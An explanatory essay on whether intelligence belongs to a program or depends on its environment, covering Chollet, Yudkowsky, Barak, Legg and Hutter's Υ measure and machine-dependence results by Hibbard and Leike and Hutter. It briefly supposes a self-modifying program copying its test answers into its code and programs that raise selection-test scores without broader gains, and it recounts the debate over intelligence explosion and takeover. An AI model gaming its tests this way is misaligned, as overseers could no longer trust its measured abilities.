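Intelligence could still belong to agents even if they have no single ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies that all intelligent beings fall on a line from less to more intelligent. It predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, but argues that such failures alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either. A system could therefore have general intelligence of its own even if no one could say whether it had more or less than a person. Smith's definition similarly leaves two programs unranked if each does better than the other on some test.

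### Chollet's two arguments

The AI researcher François Chollet argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a program improves itself faster and faster. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that this idea treats intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. Chollet thinks intelligence emerges from the interaction between a brain, a body and an environment. Einstein worked as a patent clerk before becoming famous, and Chollet attributes Einstein's later achievements to a genius meeting a big problem at the right time. Many people today may be as gifted but never meet such a problem. They have only what Chollet calls "potential intelligence", which Chollet equates with the performance of the brain, or a high IQ.

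Anyone who draws this distinction accepts much of the opposing view. Potential intelligence belongs to the brain, and Einstein presumably had as much of it before he found the right problem as after. Many people also mean potential intelligence when they say "intelligence", so the disagreement is partly about which of the two things to call by that word.

Chollet also predicts limits to self-improvement, because improving one part of a system with many interdependent parts soon makes another part the bottleneck. For example, a scientist who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for the same experiments. Chollet believes that very smart people already face such limits, and that upgrading a brain alone would therefore not make its achievements explode. If so, a self-improving program would gain less than its designers hoped, but it might still be able to tell which changes were improvements.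 Chollet had argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that, to a chimpanzee, humans already have the almost supernatural power over their environment that Chollet found implausible.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turned the relational view into a definition. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, taking these things into account:

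- Priors are what the system knows about the tasks before it starts, including anything its designers built in.
- Experience is the practice or data it receives.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks go beyond what its priors and experience have prepared it for.

Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because a designer can give a program skill by training it on more data or by building the skill in. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent by this definition because it needed far less experience.

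Chollet's definition is relational by design, because a system has no score until someone states the scope. For example, one program might learn a new board game in ten attempts but need a thousand to learn a new maze, while another learns mazes quickly and games slowly. Which program is more intelligent depends on whether the scope is board games or mazes. Υ also depends on a set of environments and their weights, but Legg and Hutter tried to fix these once for every agent. Chollet requires whoever uses the measure to choose the tasks openly, and the score is definite once they have chosen.

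The two definitions also treat built-in knowledge differently. A large enough lookup table, like the one Block imagined, could have a high Υ, but Chollet would count its contents as priors and give it almost no credit. Similarly, a program that modifies itself by copying the answers to its own test into its code would become more skilled at the test without becoming more intelligent by Chollet's definition. To detect the difference, an evaluator would have to track what the program had learned from as well as its score.

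### Software and its interpreter

Chollet, like Barack and Jaegle, considers what surrounds an agent, while Michael Timothy Bennett questions whether software has any behaviour of its own. Software is a string of symbols that does nothing until hardware interprets it. One processor might read a string of bits as an instruction to add two numbers, while another reads the same bits as an error and stops. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett uses the term "computational dualism" for the habit of treating software as an intelligent thing separate from the machine that runs it. The name recalls the philosophical doctrine that mind and body are separate substances.

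Legg and Hutter have a partial answer, because Υ scores an agent's behaviour, which already reflects the effect of any interpreter. But that makes Υ a property of the code and the machine together, so two copies of the same code could score differently on different hardware.

This creates a smaller version of rwallace's problem. A program could contain a description of its processor, just as Turing's universal machine reads descriptions of other machines, and could use it to work out what a change to its code would do. But the program could not tell from the description alone whether it matched the actual chip. Engineers test chips thoroughly, so a program's description of its processor is usually far more reliable than its description of its users.

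Bennett instead treats cognition as a process within the environment. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls this view enactive and says that an enactive theory faces the challenge of describing the whole system. Bennett still wants an objective account of intelligence, and proposes that a system generalises well when the constraints on what it does are as loose as they can be while still meeting its requirements. Bennett calls this looseness "weakness". For example, a delivery robot could follow the rule "leave by the east door" or "leave by any open door". Both rules work while the east door is open, but only the looser one works when someone locks it.

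Weakness concerns what a rule allows, whereas Kolmogorov complexity concerns the length of the text that expresses it. Bennett doesn't regard the two as rivals, and a rule can be both loose and short. His approach treats software and hardware as one system, aiming to save energy as well as data. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores the use of these resources. However, something still has to set the requirements. A robot that had to leave by the east door for safety would do worse with the looser rule.

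### Speeding up the mind and the world

A relational element also appears in the work of Hutter, who helped to devise Υ. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks what happens when an agent, its environment or both run faster. Hutter's answers depend on the ratio between the two speeds:

| What speeds up | What happens to the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | Nothing changes unless there is an outside clock |
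| Environment only | The agent has more information for each decision but less time to think |
| Agent only | The agent has more time to think but less new information for each decision |

Hutter expects that an agent with limited computing power can use only so much information, and that extra thinking can extract only so much from the information an agent has.

Hutter also considers the case in which the program and its environment speed up together. He imagines a society of simulated minds in a virtual world. If the owners of the computer double the speed of everything in it, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. Outsiders see them do twice as much in an hour. If the speed kept rising quickly enough, an endless future for the inhabitants could fit into a finite stretch of outside time. But Hutter doubts that anyone would see intelligence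 explode, because life inside would feel normal and people outside would eventually be unable to follow what was going on.

The owners could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. Each individual's intelligence would stay within the same limits, but the society as a whole might become more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter thinks this is uncertain, because decisions do not clearly become more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

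Υ does not account for speed because its environments wait for the agent to act, but real environments often don't. A program that drives a car or trades shares may succeed only because it reacts in time, and whether it is fast enough depends on the traffic or the other traders. A program could count the steps it saves by rewriting its code, but it could not determine from the code whether saving them would help it drive.

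How much a program can improve also depends on its environment. Hutter imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. Simple programs can learn to play perfectly, and after that nothing can make them more intelligent in that world, even if they become faster. A world of chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it takes too much computing power, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Υ has an upper limit of the same kind, which is AIXI's score.

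Such a limit seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, but Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which agents survive. If so, even someone who accepts Υ as the measure of intelligence would need to know an agent's competitors to judge how much a small improvement mattered.

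## The view that intelligence is a property of programs relative to a regular world

People who hold the third position accept that a program's success depends on its environment. Hutter's world of nothing but tic-tac-toe, for example, limits what any program can achieve. But programs run in our world, which is orderly. People who hold this position think the environments a program is likely to run in have so much in common that we can usually speak of intelligence as though it belonged to the program.

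We already treat weight this way. A suitcase would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon, so its weight is a relational property, but an airline can write the weight on a label because all its flights are on Earth. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, rwallace blamed belief in runaway self-improvement partly on "confusion between properties of a program and properties of the world". If the third position is right, this confusion is usually harmless, as it is when the airline treats weight as a property of the suitcase alone.

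### The replies to rwallace

One participant told rwallace that our environments are a small and extremely regular part of what is possible, so success on a few tasks seems to predict success on most tasks that might plausibly come up later. If it does, a program can tell improvements from bugs by measuring its success on a few tasks, without trying every change in every setting.

The Arbital article *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* uses protein folding to show how an orderly world can make a problem easier. No known method efficiently finds the lowest-energy shape for every possible chain of amino acids. But living things mostly use proteins that reliably fold into one shape, so the problem is easier for real proteins than it is in general.

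The participant also offered EURISKO as a program that had measured its own success, if only "in fits and starts". This is weak evidence. Another user pointed out that only Lenat had seen the source code, and the user who started the thread complained that no one had reproduced the results.

rwallace's example of the user interface shows what regularity leaves open. Testing the arrows on English readers would mislead a program that was about to serve Arabic readers, even though both groups live under the same laws of physics. A change that made the program better at learning conventions from its users, however, would help it with both. So the argument from regularity works better for changes to how a program learns than for changes to what it has already learned.

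The same participant also argued more generally that if people have any way of telling whether a change is a bug or an improvement, a program could run an algorithm that does the same. rwallace answered that programmers don't rely on thought alone but run the new version, watch users struggle with it and read their complaints, and that an algorithm that copied the programmers would have to do these things too.

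Both points are right and compatible. If a computer can do what a programmer's brain does, programs are at no special disadvantage, and a program could sometimes recognise its own improvements. But it doesn't follow that it could recognise them by reading its own code. Rwallace's critics also accepted that an AI would learn from its environment, so the two sides largely agreed that contact with the world is necessary. They disagreed about how much contact it takes and how far a program can trust a few results.

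Another reply concerned predicting future observations from past ones, a task that relates a program to the world. The participant who raised it argued that getting better at this task is a matter of trading off time, memory and accuracy, so rwallace's objection does not hold in every case. This is often right for time and memory, since a program can sometimes prove, without further observations, that a rewrite makes the same predictions in half the time. But accuracy depends on the environment, because a program that predicts tomorrow will resemble today is accurate only where it does.

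### Some predictors are more general than others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, works through a case of this kind in MIRI's 2017 reply to Chollet. Suppose a program has to predict a series of coin tosses, and the coin may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails:

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads 5/6. Someone in the EURISKO thread asked how anyone knows that what has worked 15 times will work again. As long as the conditions stay the same, the rule gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, that it will.

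The table compares this rule with a simpler predictor and a more elaborate one. Each guesses the side to which it gives the higher probability, and the figures are the long-run share of correct guesses.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 73% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
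| Laplace's rule plus a search for repeating patterns | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each predictor does at least as well as the one above it in every column. We can therefore rank them without deciding how much each column counts, whereas Legg and Hutter needed weights to rank their agents. The fixed predictor, a specialist, keeps one advantage because it is right about the first coin from the first toss. But Laplace's rule gets close within about a dozen tosses, so this advantage is small unless those first tosses matter a great deal.

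The ranking depends on which columns the table includes. If we added a world in which the coin always lands on the side the pattern-seeker did not guess, the pattern-seeker would score 0 there. Nothing in its code rules out such a world. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on the fact that, in our universe, a coin that has landed heads a million times is more likely to land heads again than tails. He ranks people above Laplace's rule, because they notice patterns that it misses, and Solomonoff induction above people. Solomonoff induction is an uncomputable method that considers every computable pattern and gives simpler ones more weight, as AIXI does.

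### Optimisation across domains

Prediction is only part of what people mean by intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered chess games towards positions that it counted as wins, while Kasparov tried to steer them elsewhere. A better optimiser can reach outcomes that make up a smaller fraction of the possibilities. If one random design in a thousand makes a bridge that holds a car, and one in a million makes a bridge that holds a train, an engineer who can produce the railway bridge is a better optimiser than one who can produce only the car bridge.

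People can work across many domains, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also produces excellent designs in many domains, but it is less efficient than human engineers because it takes far longer. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Smith, and disagrees with Legg and Hutter, that a measure of intelligence should count how much computation is used.

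This definition is relational, because both the ranking of outcomes and the range of domains come from outside the program. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common internally, but we call them all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. A petrol engine needs air to run, but dealers still quote its power as a property of the engine.

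Yudkowsky warns against relying on the definition too much. An early scientist who defined fire as the release of phlogiston would have built a mistaken theory into the question of why fire is hot. It would have been better to point at the bright stuff coming out of the burning sticks. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks it may be wiser to point at whatever lets brains play chess, price bonds and figure out gravity, and to ask what would happen if a machine had a lot of it.

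For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejects definitions of self-improvement that ignore what a program can do. Mahoney had proposed one that requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity. If the system uses no randomness, anyone can reproduce its current state from its original code and the number of steps it has run, and a number up to a million fits in about 20 bits. Its complexity can therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of its running time. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this result but thinks it doesn't affect whether a machine could invent powerful technology.

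### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

In a 2017 essay, Chollet accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a brain in a jar that could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky said that he knew of no major technical writer who claimed this. He claimed instead that some systems work well in a very wide range of situations. People did not evolve to live on the Moon, he argued, but they could walk there because it resembles the Earth at a deep enough level. Electrons have the same charge there, and past experience is still a guide to the future. He conceded that people would not do well at all in a universe where the future bore no compact relation to the past.

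Barack and Jaegle could reply that the astronauts took much of their environment on Earth with them, including air. But people on Earth worked out what to take before anyone had been to the Moon, which they could do only because the same physics applies in both places.

Chollet also argued that all known intelligence is specialised. AI systems played Go or classified images, an octopus was specialised for living as an octopus, and a human brain might never learn to use an octopus's body. The point about AI is out of date, since a single language model now handles many different tasks. Yudkowsky thought a human brain might or might not be able to learn to use an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed predictor, which always predicts 73% heads. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also predicts 73% but would fall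 to about 13% after a thousand more tosses of a coin with 7% heads. In any case, people at a console could probably learn to control a robot octopus, much as they have learned to fly aircraft.

Chollet also cited children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language. Yudkowsky answered that human children have reliably grown up among people, so evolution did not select for brains that develop without them. Sight also fails to develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. These cases show that human brains need certain surroundings to develop, but not how much a designed brain would depend on its surroundings.

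Yudkowsky agreed that any general learner needs some experience to master a particular problem, but denied that it must need a lot. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that had recently become far better at Go than any person after three days of playing against itself, with no human games to study. He saw no strong reason why a more general program could not overtake people at scientific investigation in the same way.

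rwallace's comment on EURISKO's wargame applies here as well. AlphaGo Zero contained the complete rules of Go, so every practice game was a real game of Go, whereas no program contains the complete rules of a chemistry laboratory or a stock market. Yudkowsky pointed out that human civilisation also taught itself, without any help from aliens. But it did so by acting in the world, and this is the kind of contact that rwallace said was necessary.

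Chollet argued that a superhuman brain would not take over the world, because people with exceptional IQs don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are nearly alike, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that people couldn't. He accepted that surroundings slow progress. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up only 50 times.

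### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, responded to the same essay in December 2017 and agreed with more of it. He accepted that people who changed history typically needed more than intelligence, and mentioned William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who lived in obscurity as an adult. He also expected an algorithm to reach the highest possible IQ score soon, but did not think this was what people should worry about.

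Barak disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science, which Chollet had called linear. Barak thinks it is accelerating, because scientists use progress to make more progress. For instance, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed it on bureaucracy, so the two critics disagree about the evidence.

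Barak's examples fit the idea of a regular world, since discoveries would rarely carry over between fields that had nothing in common. But the ability that grows in these examples belongs to a society with its tools and knowledge, which is closer to an agent in a context than to a program alone. Barak also doubted that thinking of algorithms in human terms is any more helpful than thinking of the weather as gods was.

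### A bundle of abilities, like strength

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the word "intelligence" against doubts of this kind by comparing intelligence to physical strength. Its author, Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who ranked agents by election), regards concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. Nobody could list them all, but nearly all of them are correlated, so using one word saves time. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler in the same sense, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

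*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about two siblings. They may be hard to compare if each is better than the other at one thing, but it seems silly to insist that they are equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

Alexander explains these correlations mainly by what is inside the body. Arm muscles are similar to leg muscles, and age weakens both. Different mental skills draw on the same brain, and animals with more neurons tend to be better at a wide range of tasks. The participant who answered rwallace instead explains the correlations by similarities between tasks in the world. If tasks are alike, whatever works on one tends to work on others.

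These explanations have different consequences for a program that modifies itself. If tasks are alike, a change that helps with some of them should usually help with the rest. If the correlation comes from shared machinery, a program that can rewrite itself piece by piece might destroy the correlation. Someone who exercises only the right hand gets a stronger grip without getting much stronger elsewhere, so grip becomes a poor guide to their overall strength. A program that keeps every change that raises its score on a few tests could likewise get better at those tests without getting much better at other tasks.

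Alexander's evidence from AI is what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the Bitter Lesson, which is that programming expert understanding into AI has worked less well than adding computing power and training data. OpenAI's models, for example, learned to use language almost perfectly, apparently without help from linguistics. This suggests that one method of learning suits many tasks, as one would expect in a regular world. However, these models trained on text about most of the tasks people then gave them, so some of their breadth may come from the breadth of their data, which Chollet would count as experience.

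The idea of an intelligence explosion makes sense even if intelligence is only a loose bundle of abilities. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it and become stronger still. He adds that this shows only that the idea is coherent, not that an explosion will happen.

### Concessions and possible refutations

People who hold the third position concede to rwallace that a program's abilities depend on the world and that the program needs some experience of it. They also accept that no program can be good at everything. *General intelligence* illustrates this with a hash function, which turns any text into a fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to compute but, if the function is secure, practically impossible to reverse. Someone could pick a long random string and publish only its fingerprint. That person would know the string, but no agent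 that fits inside the physical universe could work it out.

People who hold this view agree with Legg and Hutter that some programs are more general than others, and that a preference for simple patterns helps make them so. But Legg and Hutter built the advantage of simplicity into their measure, whereas on this view simplicity helps because our universe happens to be orderly. This view also gives up the idea of a single number for intelligence, since it leaves comparisons like the one between Einstein and Beethoven undecided.

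The position relies on facts about the world, so it could turn out to be false. By Alexander's test for "strength", which also applies to "intelligence", the word would be useless if the abilities it covers did not occur together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others.

Uneven abilities alone would not refute the position, though. A program might be good at algebra and poor at reading maps, while each new version improved on the last at both. An algebra test would then still be a good guide to whether a change was an improvement. It would be much more damaging if modifications kept raising scores on the tests used to select them while other abilities stayed the same or got worse. Sakana AI's coding agent is modest evidence against that pattern, because its gains carried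 over to programming tasks not used to select it.

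## Whether the weighting of environments can be objective

Υ gives simple environments most of the weight, but which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter warned that a different reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. If they are right, we can still treat Υ as a property of the program; otherwise, someone has to choose a reference machine before a program can have a score.

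### The invariance theorem

The main reason for thinking the choice harmless is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages LISP and Python as an example. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of a LISP program makes the combination a Python program, so the shortest Python program for x exceeds the shortest LISP program by at most the interpreter's length. A Python interpreter written in LISP gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, and *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses a single constant for both bounds.

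For long objects, the constant may hardly matter. Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that the choice of machine could avoid being arbitrary, but guessed that reasonable choices would give complexities differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A text as long as *War and Peace* takes millions of bits to describe, so its complexity would be well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, suggest larger constants, between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, because an interpreter for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on early home computers.

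Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a difference of c bits in an environment's complexity multiplies or divides its weight by 2^c. Ten bits make a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits a factor of about 10^30. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that they stay within such a factor is nearly useless. If c is 10, the theorem allows an agent that scores 0.3 on one machine to score anything from 0.0003 to 1 on the other. Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, who wrote in 1977 that where complexity appears in an exponent, a constant is acceptable in practice only if it is at most tens of bits, and ideally a few.

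In the toy case with agents A and B, a two-bit difference in program length is enough. On a second machine, the shortest programs for the three environments might take 4, 2 and 6 bits instead of 2, 4 and 6.

| Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | New weight | A's reward × weight | B's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0563 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 | 0.2250 |
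| 6 | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0016 | 0.0141 |
| Total | | | 0.108 | 0.277 |

A leads B by 0.239 to 0.220 on the first machine, but B leads by a wide margin on the second. The agents and their rewards in each environment are the same on both machines. The lead changes because switching machines reduces the first environment's weight from four times that of the second environment to a quarter of it. If A rewrites itself as B, it becomes less intelligent as measured on the first machine and more intelligent as measured on the second.

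The theorem is much more useful for prediction. When a predictor uses Solomonoff induction on a sequence without randomness, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. A poor choice of machine causes some extra errors at the start, until the predictor has seen enough evidence to correct for it. Υ has no such correction, because its weights never change in response to evidence.

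### A machine that favours one environment

A bad choice of machine can do far more than reverse a close result. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that, for any environment one cares to choose, some universal machine makes every agent's Υ almost exactly half its reward in that environment. To build such a machine, take an ordinary universal machine and change how it reads programs:

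- The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment.
- If a program starts with ten 0s, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.
- If a program starts with between one and nine 0s followed by a 1, it never stops.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program that is placed after ten 0s. The chosen environment has a one-bit program and so a weight of 1/2. The programs for all the other environments are ten bits longer than before, which divides their weights by 1,024. Those weights added up to at most 1 on the ordinary machine, so they now total less than a thousandth. Using more 0s can make this total as small as one likes.

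Suppose the chosen environment is chess. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 there, its Υ is at least 0.45. A learner that earns 0.5 at chess and does as well as possible everywhere else scores at most 0.251. Deep Blue therefore scores well above this learner, although Legg and Hutter argued informally that it would score below even a basic one. The invariance theorem still holds for this machine, but the constant must be at least as large as the drop in the complexity of chess to a single bit.

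### What a bad prior does to AIXI

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, uses the same weights for its prior, meaning its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) investigates what happens to AIXI when the machine that determines those beliefs is badly chosen. Hutter had defined AIXI and was one of its advocates.

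Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow. They define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They then give this environment nearly all the weight, while leaving every other environment some. They call the result a dogmatic prior because AIXI follows the policy to avoid "hell", the permanent loss of reward.

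In the coin game with the biased coins, suppose the policy is to guess one head every time, and AIXI's prior makes it about 99% sure that any other guess would end its rewards for ever. AIXI learns from watching the coins that two heads come up in 64% of rounds. But guessing two heads seems worth at most about 0.01 per round, while guessing one is worth 0.32, so AIXI keeps guessing one. It never discovers its mistake, because the environment that would end its rewards and the ordinary one look identical until it makes a different guess. It would abandon the policy only if following it seemed worth less than about 0.01 per round.

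Similarly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. This doesn't happen to an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, because threats of low future reward don't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for an AIXI that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. Every program on their machine starts with a string of bits, one per round, that determines whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. Since all these strings have equal weight, the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

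With these constructions, an AIXI that uses one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an Υ that uses another. For any AIXI, there is also an Υ on which it scores nearly 0 while other agents score nearly 1. Leike and Hutter show this by putting almost all the weight on an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives the maximum otherwise. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some Υ. In the case of doing nothing, most of the weight is on environments where taking any other action leads to so little reward that no other agent can do noticeably better. Doing nothing doesn't itself get more reward than before.

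Pareto optimality compares agents without weighting environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too. If two policies act differently at some point, some environment rewards one of them forever from then on and gives the other nothing. Smith's definition compares programs in a similar way, but it avoids this result because one bad answer in Smith's tests does not spoil all the problems that follow.

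In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike frameworks that leave the choice of prior open. Three years later, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine, and that intelligence as measured by Υ is entirely subjective.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the proofs. They show that some machines produce absurd rankings of agents, but not that two reasonable machines would produce different rankings of the agents anyone is likely to build. Legg and Veness's experiment can't settle this, since it used only one machine. But a defender of Υ still needs a reason to exclude the absurd machines. The reason can't be that they rank the wrong agents first, because Υ was supposed to determine which agents should rank first.

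Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration, and one remedy does not depend on the machine. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp deliberately explores more than AIXI, and in every computable environment its long-run average performance approaches the best still available to it. But an agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where rewards stay low whatever it does, since it is then doing as well as it still can. BayesExp also has to take actions that, on its own evidence, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So this standard is objective, but few people would accept it as a definition of intelligence.

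### Choosing a natural machine

The most obvious fix is to require a simple universal machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions choosing the one with the fewest internal states. That would exclude a machine with chess built into it, because the rules of chess would need many states.

A looser limit might not exclude a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter worked out roughly how many extra bits an ordinary machine and a dogmatic one need to simulate each other. With the 1% figure from the coin game, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one. To run the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs roughly the length of its own description plus that of the policy the other is dogmatic about. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, so a machine dogmatic about it need not be much more complicated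 than an ordinary one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that requiring short translations to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of that standard.

Choosing the smallest machine avoids this, but which machine is smallest depends on how size is measured. For example, designers can often reduce the number of states by giving a machine more symbols to write. Several people have proposed particular machines anyway. Levin described one in 1977, and Gregory Chaitin later built one around a version of LISP. John Tromp used a minimal language called combinatory logic, in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues report that nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's machine or Chaitin's.

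Bauwens and colleagues also asked whether a stricter mathematical requirement would narrow the choice of machine. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities never exceed those of any other machine by more than a constant. Ray Solomonoff required the machine to run any other machine's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix, which fewer machines can do. But Bauwens and colleagues proved that, for complexity as Υ uses it, every machine that meets Kolmogorov's requirement has a counterpart that meets Solomonoff's and gives every string the same complexity. The stricter requirement therefore allows all the same ways of assigning complexities. They also showed how to tailor a machine so that about a hundred chosen inequalities hold with constants of about 10 bits, which suggests that small constants are poor evidence that a machine is natural.

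Researchers could still agree on a machine, much as they once agreed on the length of a metre. This would add no facts about the world to the measure, and with enough computing power a program could then estimate its own Υ in isolation. However, the agreement would be no reason to expect a program with a higher score to be more useful.

### Using every machine at once

Another approach is to avoid choosing a universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a theory that uses the same kind of prior, counting as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine. This works well for many theorems about long-run prediction.

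If agent A ranked above agent B only when it scored higher on every machine, no agent would ever rank above another under Υ. By Hibbard's theorem, A would have to do at least as well as B in every environment, since otherwise someone could pick a machine that favours an environment where B does better. But by Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one.

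A more promising idea is to average over machines and give unnatural ones little weight. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* treats a machine as unnatural if it is hard for other machines to simulate. The paper's example is a string of a million coin tosses, which would have a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. On a machine that prints this string when given the program "0", and runs ordinary programs after a "1", the string's weight is more than 1/2. This machine can simulate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate it.

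To turn this into numbers, Müller imagines feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine may behave like a different universal machine, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. But Müller proved that no such shares exist. The walk can enter a chain of machines, each of which almost always leads to a slightly modified copy of itself, and never come back. Müller compares this to a computer virus.

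Stable shares exist for some smaller collections of machines, but someone has to choose the collection. Müller showed that no collection is uniquely best, because relabelling the machines' outputs turns any suitable collection into another that is just as good. For instance, a string of bits describing a box of gas could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two strings may have different complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. The proof covers only the random walk, so the wider conclusion is an argument rather than a proved result. That argument also applies to Υ, because someone has to decide how to write an agent's observations and actions as symbols.

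### Leaving out simple environments

Hibbard proposed removing the simple environments that make the one-bit program trick possible. In the first version, an environment is a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. This version counts only tables whose number of states lies between a lower and an upper limit, and it gives equal weight to all tables of the same size.

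This prevents a few tiny environments from deciding the score. It also makes the number of environments finite, so the more complex ones no longer need to have less weight. Hibbard thinks they should arguably have more. Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in Υ are questions, and longer programs are harder questions.

Equal weights also leave no reference machine that someone could choose to favour a particular agent. But Hibbard proved that with equal weights, every agent gets the same score if the environments can never return to an earlier state, because past events in such a collection of environments give no information about what will happen next. For agents to benefit from learning, the weights have to favour environments with some regularity.

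Hibbard therefore went back to program length, this time with a minimum and a maximum. Someone who could also choose the language could still give a favourite environment a program of exactly the minimum length and exclude all the others by making their programs longer than the maximum. So the limits depend on Hibbard's other requirement, that the environments be written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations.

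Hibbard chose numbers because people describe the physical world largely with numerical variables, and because numbers make it easier to recognise similarities between situations. Hibbard acknowledges that this choice skews the environments towards ones that resemble our world. The measure then depends on the empirical fact that numerical languages describe our world well. Hibbard accepts this and thinks a measure is useful because of the way its weights abstract from our world.

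### Letting physics choose the machine

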